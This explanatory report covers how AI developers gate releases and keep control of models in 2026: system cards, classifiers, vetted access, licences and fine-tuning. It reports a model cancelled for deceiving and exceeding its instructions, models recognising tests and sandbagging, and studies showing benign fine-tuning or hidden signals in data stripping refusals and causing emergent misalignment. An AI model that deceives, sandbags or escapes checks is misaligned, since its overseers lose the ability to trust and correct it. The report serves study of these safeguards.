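OpenAI planned to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company expected the model to be much better at working without human help. In late September, OpenAI canceled the release. Saachi Jain, who oversees safety at the company, said that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in order to finish a task.

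GPT-6.1 Astra failed the gate because of what it tended to do with its abilities. The thresholds in the 2025 framework instead measure what a model can do, and GPT-6 Astra had already passed the gate with a Critical rating for hacking. People also have fewer chances to notice and correct a more independent model's mistakes, so the same tendency to deceive does more harm.

News of the decision to drop the release broke the day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI kept the base model, however, and said it would use that model for later versions of GPT-6 while working on the faults. OpenAI therefore lost some sales and the training done after the base model, but not the most expensive part of building the model.

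Anthropic made a similar choice on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay for its latest model. The company had found that its misuse classifiers, which look for harmful requests, were not yet good enough for such a capable model. It also limited employees' use of a model while it improved its monitoring and controls, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The restriction on staff addressed the separate danger of a model taking unauthorised actions by itself, which better misuse classifiers would do little to prevent.

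Amodei said the delay could grow longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Setting a date for a new decision is better than fixing a launch date, because Anthropic can still decide against launching. But Anthropic judges its own progress, and readers can't tell from his statement what result would lead to a further delay.

The two delays are the best evidence that company gates can stop a valuable product. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how, a few months earlier, OpenAI had paused some of its work while Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Neither delay shows how many models passed when they should have failed, which is much harder to find out.

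### System cards

When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a major model, it publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's tests, risk ratings and safeguards. The card is the main public record of why the company thought the release was acceptable. Researchers can use it to compare the developer's predictions with later events, and companies building on the model can check the card for weaknesses that matter to their own products.

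The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show where the company saw difficulties. Jailbreaks and prompt injection take up about four pages, and monitorability nearly thirty. The card also has sections on outside tests by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The card includes a change log so that readers can follow later corrections.

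Both models in that card are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra is rated High for AI self-improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). A customer who needs a safeguard against hacking should therefore not assume that the smaller model is harmless.

Cards are now so long that readers need help interpreting them. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) published a detailed reading, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, four days after the launch, when customers were already using the models. He skipped the many parts that have to be there "in case something goes wrong" but contain no surprises. A card published on launch day lets outsiders criticise the release decision but not influence it. The developer also writes the card and chooses the tests in it. Because cards accompany releases, the public sees much more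 evidence about models that developers approved for release than about models they rejected.

### When a model recognises a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which weakens all this evidence. In the UK institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware that the situation wasn't real. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the results worrying because "the model's reasoning is uncertain and it still attacks", even when it had stated that the targets were real.

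A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. The model might attack more freely because it infers that nobody can be hurt, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. Understating the danger is the worse error for a release gate. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5 percent of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60 percent of the tests, it misbehaves only in the other 40 percent, and the measured rate is 0.4 × 5, or 2 percent. If a new version recognises 90 percent of the tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5 percent. The card would show a fourfold improvement, although the new version would still misbehave in 5 percent of real tasks.

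A model may also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators are supposed to find a test that overcomes sandbagging, or else assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Setting that limit requires a good estimate of how much the model is holding back, which is hard to make for a model like Astra, which could underperform on request without being detected.

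Replaying real work partly addresses this problem. The Codex records come from genuine tasks, so a model has fewer clues that it is being tested than it would in an invented story about a company. Replay works best for the kinds of work staff already do, and it can't cover uses that only become possible with the new model.

### How much a company's own assurance is worth

On 20 October 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training.

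METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review reaches the same conclusion as Anthropic but undermines much of the argument for it. If the risk is low because the models are limited, the conclusion no longer holds when the models improve. Six weeks later, Anthropic delayed a more capable model because its safeguards weren't ready, which is consistent with METR's concern.

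Evidence on earlier promises is less encouraging. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, including testing models before release. On average, the companies earned just over half the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

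The researchers scored what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights without disclosing it would have received no credit. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, but the public can't tell an undisclosed safeguard from a missing one, and a company has little reason to spend money on keeping a commitment that nobody can check.

Companies can also change their commitments. Anthropic replaced its promise to stop training, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework just as a model approached the top threshold. OpenAI's 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Revision is sometimes sensible, since nobody in 2025 knew exactly what a Critical model would be like, but rules that a company can rewrite under pressure provide the least protection when competition is strongest.

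### Who should run the gate

Part of the developers' case for running their own release checks is that they have the model, its training history and the alerts raised when staff use it, and can write a new test within days of seeing a new failure. OpenAI argued in its 2025 framework that companies were releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. A regulator with a fixed list of tests would probably have missed GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users, as OpenAI did, and might have taken longer to add a test for it.

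Amodei also argues that a company can influence its competitors by example. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one developer shows that careful practices are possible and market forces push others to adopt them. The delays of autumn 2026 offer some support, since both leading American developers accepted real costs though no law required them to.

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra but thinks the company shouldn't have been the one to decide. A company has strong financial reasons to offer the best model available, and its rivals may use any delay to overtake it. He also points to OpenAI's failures to contain its models and to tell outsiders promptly about incidents. On this view, one company's good decision gives little assurance about its next one, or about the decisions of companies that are further behind and have more to gain by hurrying.

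Both developers have started to give outside assessors more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduced assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. These assessors can see more than someone who reads a system card on launch day, and METR's experience with the withheld examples suggests that the additional information could change their conclusions.

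They still work at the company's invitation, and the company makes the final decision. Amodei wants to go further and has suggested a new law that would let a federal centre for AI standards determine when a pause in training is warranted. He says he prefers such pauses to limits on computing power because pauses reward developers for building safer technology. A government body with that authority could hold back a model that the company's leaders wanted to release.

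## Forms of release and the control that remains

A developer that decides to release a model must also decide how much access to give. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a range from fully closed to fully open. More open releases let more people study and improve a model, but leave the developer less control over what those people do.

### Degrees of access

A fully closed model stays inside the organisation that built it. Hosted access here means that outsiders can use the model only through a chat page or similar interface. API access also lets them connect their own software and sometimes fine-tune the model. A downloadable model comes with its weights. A fully open release adds the training data, code and documentation, so others can try to reproduce the model as well as run it.

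Solaiman also lists gradual or staged release as a separate level. The World Economic Forum leaves it out of the Presidio framework and keeps the other five. Staging describes when access is given, since a developer can apply it to more than one kind of access. Who gets access is also a separate choice from the kind of access, because a provider can open the same API to everyone or only to approved customers.

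| Guardrail | Fully closed | Hosted | API | Downloadable | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Developer runs them | Provider runs them | Provider runs them | Users can remove them | Users can remove them |
| Account checks | Staff only | Every user | Every customer | At download, if at all | None |
| Usage monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the customer's own users may be hidden | No | No |
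| Correction | Changes the only copy | Changes the only copy | Changes the only copy | New version, but old copies remain | New version, but old copies remain |
| Withdrawal | Complete | Complete | Complete | Stops new downloads only | Stops new downloads only |
| Licence or terms of use | Staff rules | Contract, backed by software | Contract, backed by software | Legal action | Legal action |

A developer loses most of its control over a model when it moves from offering API access to letting people download the weights, because anyone with the weights can remove the filters. Publishing the training data as well lets outsiders learn much more, but reduces the developer's control only a little further.

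A developer can restrict downloads to approved people, but it can't stop them from passing on the files. In 2022, Stability AI cautiously offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days later.

Companies can also host open-weight models that others have built. The host can run filters and check accounts as the original developer could, but a customer who dislikes its rules can download the model instead.

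### A request to a hosted model

Suppose a student asks a hosted chatbot how a certain virus spreads. The provider's software checks that the account is in good standing and within its usage limit. An input classifier then scores the question. If the score is below the threshold, the question goes to the model, which may still refuse because of its training. As the model writes its answer, an output classifier scores the text and can cut it off partway. If neither classifier blocks the exchange, the student gets a full answer, and the provider may keep a record of the exchange.

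*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes the main ways providers build these classifiers. The simplest is to give a general-purpose language model instructions for spotting harmful text, but this is expensive when there are many messages. A language model fine-tuned for the job usually costs less to run but takes longer to develop. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the main model's internal signals, costs the least, though it usually needs retraining for each new version of the model.

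When a classifier flags something, the provider can block or change the answer, end the session, or pass the exchange to a human reviewer. In severe cases it may contact the police. Human reviewers read messages that users may have thought were private.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as harmful. Solaiman notes that Stable Diffusion's filter mainly blocked sexual images and let through violence and gore. Blocking sensitive topics can shut out harmless material about whole groups of people. Users of a hosted model have to accept its provider's choices on these questions.

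### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has measured both kinds of error in its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its first system, a pair of classifiers that check inputs and outputs. The company wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution, and used it to generate artificial training examples. This constitution is separate from the one that guides Claude's behaviour. When a new threat appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples. The system refused 0.38 percent of real traffic and required 23 percent more computing.

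In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a series of improvements. They began with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question because some harmful answers look innocent by themselves. This classifier was more accurate but used more compute. They then reduced the compute needed by checking in stages, as OpenAI's internal monitoring does, so that only suspicious exchanges reach the more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version, a probe does the screening and passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic.

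For those exchanges, the system takes a weighted average of the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores works better than using either score alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Combining two ordinary classifiers helped less because their mistakes were more similar.

To measure misses, the company paid testers to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against checklists. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. The researchers recorded a high-risk breach when a method worked on more than five of the eight questions.

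| System | Attempts | High-risk breaches | Breaches per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

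The biggest improvement is in cost. If the older system still added 23 percent to the cost of running the model, the newest would add about 0.8 percent, which is low enough for a provider to run the filter on every message.

The evidence on missed attacks is weaker. Testers found only one breach in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate they would have found three or four, so the result is encouraging but could be partly luck. No method got past the final system on all eight questions. Experts working outside the paid programme found general methods that defeated the two-stage system that lacked the probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

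The fall in refusals is also smaller than the comparison with 2025 suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported that year, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent. At 0.05 percent, the filter would refuse 500 of every million requests. Some of those are presumably harmful, so the rate of false blocks is lower. But the average covers all traffic, and false blocks probably mostly affect people who work in biology and chemistry. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers did.

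Anthropic has since published figures for Fable 5, a more capable model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a classifier added in July blocks one known jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases. In August the company updated the model's biology classifiers. In its tests, the system then downgraded its handling of biology questions 85 percent less often, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026). Fable 5 still restricts specialised biological research and drug development.

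These figures measure different errors. The 99 percent covers a single technique and is weak evidence about new ones. The 85 percent shows that the filter interferes less often, which is an improvement only if it doesn't also miss more harmful requests.

### Usage policies and accounts

A usage policy prohibits customers from using a model for certain purposes, such as writing malicious software or harassing people. The policy is a procedural guardrail, but a provider that hosts the model can enforce much of it through customers' accounts.

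Rate limits are a simple example. An account might be allowed 100 requests, refilled at ten a minute. This stops a single customer from overloading the service and slows down anyone searching for a way past the filters. An attacker limited to 1,000 requests a day on one account would need more than six months to match the number of attempts Anthropic's testers made on the final system, and the provider could notice the long run of blocked requests during that time.

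The provider can suspend an attacker's account, but this works badly if the attacker can quickly open a new one. Its value therefore depends on how well the provider checks identities. Stored records let staff look for patterns across weeks of use that a filter judging one exchange at a time would miss. The Frontier Model Forum points out that thorough records create a privacy problem, since many users don't want a company to keep their conversations.

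Suspension is less precise when the customer is another company. If a hospital's chatbot uses an API, the provider may see thousands of patients' questions arriving through a single account. Suspending that account to stop one abusive patient would cut off all the others. The hospital can identify and block that patient, so a provider may reasonably require its business customers to monitor their own users.

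### Access for vetted users

A filter screens requests by their content, but the same request can be safe from one person and dangerous from another. Security staff, for example, look for software flaws to fix them, while criminals look for the same flaws to exploit them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work for this reason. Blocking this work makes attacks harder but also deprives defenders of a useful tool.

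Anthropic relaxes its filters for people it has checked. Its Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

| Tier | Work allowed | Who may join |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software, researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
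| Red Team | The above, plus authorised attacks on systems to test them | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Fewest restrictions, for testing power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | A small group, which Anthropic vets together with the US government |

In return, members accept closer monitoring, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). This is a sensible exchange, because a provider that blocks less has more need to know what members do.

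The benefits appear to be large. An earlier programme gave selected organisations access to Anthropic's strongest hacking models, which they used to find at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws have so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic considers the total an undercount because it surveyed only some of its partners. The count does not cover how many of the flaws defenders repaired or whether anyone abused the access.

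A stolen account is a danger because the thief would also get its relaxed filters. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI gives the programme's principle that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. OpenAI later added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

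Individual members must show government identification. Since September they have also had to log in with a passkey, a digital credential that here depends on a physical device, so a thief can't get in with a password alone. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members who don't comply go back to standard access. OpenAI can therefore enforce the rule without cutting them off from ChatGPT.

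Vetting favours people who already have credentials. A self-taught researcher in a country whose documents a provider can't check may be just as trustworthy as a bank's security team, but will find this harder to prove.

### Staged release and government approval

In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and watches for problems between steps. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four increasingly large versions over nine months while it and its partners studied possible misuse. With a hosted model, the developer can reverse a step if something goes wrong. OpenAI did this when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

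In June 2026 the US government used the same controls. A directive from President Trump barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two hosted models Anthropic had just launched, and the company took both offline. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that officials let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies two weeks later. Fable 5 returned in July with the new classifier, which targets the jailbreak that had prompted the government's restrictions.

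That same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration. It called the restriction temporary and said such government control of access should not "become the long-term default".

The episode shows that a provider can withdraw a hosted model completely and within days, and that customers have little say. Those who had already built on Fable 5 lost it through no fault of their own. The rules for early access were also unclear. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies competing to join a government list of "trusted partners" amid confusion about how the programme worked.

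### Licences that restrict use

The developer of a downloadable model can't suspend anyone's account, so it has to rely on a licence. Ordinary open-source licences allow almost any use and mainly require people to keep the author's copyright notice. A responsible AI licence (RAIL) also forbids certain uses, such as surveillance or the generation of misinformation.

Such licences have become much more common. In September 2022, 0.54 percent of the model pages on Hugging Face used one type of RAIL, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found RAILs on 12.1 percent of models there and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5 percent.

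Solaiman considers licences hard to enforce for downloadable models because nobody can fully monitor how people use them, and legal action is expensive. Websites that distribute models can sometimes help with enforcement. Hugging Face removed two models connected with Xi Jinping, China's leader, and its staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence to justify a removal.

### How licence terms get lost

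A licence can guide users only if they see it, and most of its terms disappear before a model reaches a finished application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced about 7,000 popular models into more than 136,000 software projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They checked that each project's code ran the model, then compared the model's licence with the project's. Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5 percent had conflicting licences, usually because the project replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one. Only 0.4 percent of the projects kept the licences written specifically for AI models, which include most restrictions on use.

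The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Applying the European Union's compatibility rules to the same links gives 3.2 percent, and the rules from an earlier study give 1.1 percent. Jewitt and colleagues argue that those older rules were written for ordinary software and overlook a common requirement in AI licences that an application pass on the original terms even if its own code has a different licence. Their higher figure is therefore a better measure of how often the terms get lost, but it doesn't show how often anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose.

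Carelessness probably explains more of the loss than defiance. The researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence in 86.4 percent of the conflicts, so most developers could have complied without changing models. In a later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined models with permissive licences, which require little more than a copy of the licence and a copyright notice. Only 3.2 percent of the models included both, and only 5.75 percent of the applications built on those models kept the notice. Keeping a notice takes almost no effort, so these developers had little reason to drop it on purpose.

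*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that when people adapt models on Hugging Face, the licences tend to drift from restrictive and commercial terms to more permissive ones. An integrator who picks an adapted model should therefore check the original model's licence as well.

### The case for open weights

Open weights let outsiders examine a model in ways that a chat page doesn't allow. They can read its internal signals, retrain it, and compare versions that differ in only one respect. They can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a provider may have changed or retired a hosted one. Some safety research, including experiments on how well safeguards survive tampering, depends on this access. Developers who adapt a model can also use it to make the model safer for their own purposes.

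Independence is a second reason, and the events of June 2026 strengthened it. A hospital abroad that relied on Fable 5 would have lost its model overnight because of a decision in Washington, while one running downloaded weights on its own computers would have kept its model and not had to send patients' questions to another company.

Solaiman's main argument for openness is that closed models concentrate power. Few organisations can afford to build the largest models, and most of them are in Western countries. If they all keep their models closed, a few companies decide which topics are acceptable and whose languages and needs deserve attention. Publishing the weights lets other people make those choices themselves, although it can't remove the values the developer has already trained into the model.

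These benefits require suitable hardware. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 3 trillion parameters would take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has. Universities and companies can rent enough machines, but well-funded criminal groups can too.

### The loss of later control

The main argument against releasing a model's weights openly is that the developer cannot take them back. If the model turns out to have a dangerous ability, the developer can publish a safer version and ask people to switch, but anyone who wants to misuse that ability has a reason to keep the old copy.

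A developer that releases a model's weights also learns less about how people misuse the model. A provider that hosts its model can learn from blocked requests and suspicious accounts how people are trying to misuse it, and improve its classifiers accordingly. With downloaded weights, evidence of misuse tends to appear only after the harm, and it may be impossible to tell which model was involved.

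The risk of releasing a model permanently depends partly on what the model can do. Releasing one that can write passable essays and translate letters carries little risk, and the benefits to research and independence easily outweigh it. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, one misuse might do more harm than years of open research could make up for. The risk also depends on what people can already download, because another model of the same ability adds less risk than the first.

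A developer that is unsure whether to publish a model's weights can host the model first and publish them later, since it can't recall weights once they are public. Hosting for a few months would reveal some forms of misuse and give defenders time to prepare. However, the delay holds back everyone who needs the weights, and a developer with a profitable hosted service may be tempted to extend it indefinitely.

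### What must already be in the weights

Developers can publish a filter along with an open-weight model. Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard are classifiers that anyone can download and run alongside any model. They are useful to an integrator that wants to protect its customers, but someone planning to do harm will leave them out.

The only technical guardrails against that person are the ones already in the weights: the effects of filtered training data, trained refusals, and any trained resistance to tampering. Further fine-tuning can remove refusals cheaply.

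Testing therefore has to go further for an open release than for a hosted one. The developer needs to measure what the model can do without filters, then have staff spend a realistic amount of time and money trying to train the refusals away, and test the model again.

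## Guardrails in adaptation

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold a model's safety training. The weights behind a refusal also help the model translate, summarise and write code, so a developer can't lock them separately. If someone else fine-tunes the model on a hospital's leaflets, the training adjusts the weights to improve answers about the leaflets but by default does nothing to preserve the refusals, and the developer never tested the resulting model.

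### Harmless data can weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was an early warning. The team fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, then sent them 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the team counted only answers with the worst score. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on newer models, with five passes over only 100 Alpaca examples.

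| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, one pass | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca, one pass | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples, five passes | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 Alpaca examples, five passes | 7.3% | 63.6% |

Newer models are not necessarily more fragile, despite the higher figures. Guo and colleagues counted every answer that a judging model classified as unsafe. They also used smaller batches and larger steps than the 2023 team did for Llama-2, and Qi and colleagues had already found that such settings do more damage.

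The training also hurt the models' general ability. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 69 to 55 percent, a drop most developers adapting a model would notice. Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 5 points, but its rate of harmful answers rose almost ninefold. A developer who tested only the model's knowledge could easily have missed that increase.

Both newer models are fairly small, so the size of the effect in the largest models is uncertain. The effect also extends beyond text. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training on selected harmless recordings raised audio models' compliance with harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87 percent.

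### Why refusals are fragile

One explanation is that safety training changes relatively little. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises earlier findings that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the weights. Guo and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model still produced an internal signal towards refusing, but a stronger signal towards complying overrode it.

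They tested this by copying the original model's signals at the last layer into the damaged model, which restored 97 percent of its tendency to refuse. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because little computation remains after the last layer, so copying the signals there would restore most of the behaviour whatever the cause.

A simpler test gives more convincing evidence that the damaged models had kept much of what they needed to refuse. The researchers made the models begin their answers with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. In a Llama model trained on 10,000 extra safety examples before the harmless fine-tuning, the rate of harmful answers fell from 60 to 2 percent. In one trained on only 256, it fell from 86 to 35 percent.

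Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, is also fragile. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Filtering out the knowledge before training is more robust.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The models then gave toxic or malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

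Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and found it in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, cars and several other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Later experiments measured the effect in small open-weight models. The Qwen figures come from *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), and the OLMo figure comes from *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026).

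| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Insecure code | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bad medical advice | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bad legal advice | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bad security advice | 26.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Bad advice on cars, careers or education | Over 40% |

The two studies used different questions and scales, so the OLMo result doesn't show that OLMo is the weaker model. In the Qwen results, insecure code did far less damage than bad advice.

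Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Training the model on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, and the model also takes on that character's other habits. This explanation fits the result with teaching material, since a teacher may have a good reason to show students insecure code.

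A few mistakes in an adapter's training data are unlikely to cause the full effect. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad, though they warn that these are not safe limits. Subtly wrong answers, which hospital staff are more likely to overlook, also did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones.

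### Screening the training data

Anyone who fine-tunes a hosted model has to upload the training data, so the provider can check it before training. In 2023, Qi and colleagues submitted 100 openly harmful examples, and OpenAI's check blocked none of them. Three publicly available filters caught between 4 and 27 percent of the requests or answers. GPT-4 flagged all 100, so a better classifier can catch the obvious cases.

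Less obviously harmful data is much harder to catch. The same team wrote ten examples with no openly harmful content, and every filter, including GPT-4, passed them. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on them raised its rate of harmful answers from 0 to 87 percent.

A dataset can even pass on misalignment without containing any advice. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers. They deleted any sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned. Anyone who adapts a model using data written by another model should therefore check the model that wrote the data as well as the data itself.

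Screening can't do much about harmless data that weakens refusals, because there are no bad examples to find. Guo and colleagues tried choosing the Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety training. In the best case this lowered the rate of harmful answers from 83 to 54 percent. Screening also lets the provider read the customer's data, which may be unacceptable if the data includes patient records.

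### Adding good examples

A provider can mix safety examples, which show good behaviour, into the customer's fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 92 to 23 percent. With the harmless Alpaca dataset, 500 safety examples lowered the rate from 32 to 20 percent, and 1,000 did no better, leaving it well above the 5.5 percent measured before fine-tuning.

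Guo and colleagues had more success by adding safety examples after the fine-tuning. Ten were enough to bring the rate to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. But the repair may be as shallow as the safety training it replaces. Models trained on 256 extra safety examples had also started at zero, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the rate again. Anyone who adapts a model should therefore repeat the repair and the tests after each new round of training.

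Against emergent misalignment, the choice of examples matters. Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate example by how much harder it was for misaligned models to predict than for an aligned one:

s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

L is the average prediction error per token, and ε is a constant that stops examples with an unusually low error from dominating the ranking. If the errors are 1.5 and 1.0, the score is about 0.5. The researchers picked the highest-scoring examples but left out refusals, because too many made the model's ordinary answers incoherent.

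They compared this method with others on Qwen2.5-7B. To test whether a guardrail also blocked legitimate learning, they trained the model on arithmetic in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings.

| Guardrail during training | Misaligned answers, average over four bad datasets | Altered arithmetic solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 30.0% |
| 5% extra examples, chosen at random | 2.2% | 28.5% |
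| 5% extra examples, chosen by score | 1.0% | 36.1% |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | 1.6% | 0% |

The selected examples add about 5 percent to the cost of training. Scoring the candidates adds a one-time cost, which a provider could spread over many customers.

The method stops misbehaviour from spreading but leaves the original fault in place. After training on bad medical advice, the model still gave misaligned answers to 52 percent of medical questions, with or without the extra examples. Kaczér and colleagues intended this, because they wanted a guardrail that would let customers teach a model unusual tasks. A hospital would still have to check its training data for errors, because bad medical answers would be its main danger.

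### Limiting what training may change

The penalty in the table works by adding a term to the error that training tries to reduce:

total error = error on the task + λ × distance from the original model

The distance measures how much the new model's predictions differ from the old one's, and λ sets its weight. The penalty discourages harmful and useful changes alike, which explains the score of zero on altered arithmetic. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, it raised the score from 42 to 45 percent. A provider that applied the penalty to every customer would mainly fail those with the most unusual tasks.

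Another approach, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 2.4 percent of requests after LoRA training on 100 harmless examples, compared with 75 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA rate rose to 45 percent. LoRA also preserved most of the model's general knowledge.

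LoRA is therefore a sensible default for small jobs, but it doesn't prevent emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues used a form of LoRA in their experiments, and a quarter of the model's answers were misaligned after training on bad legal advice.

### Comparing the model before and after

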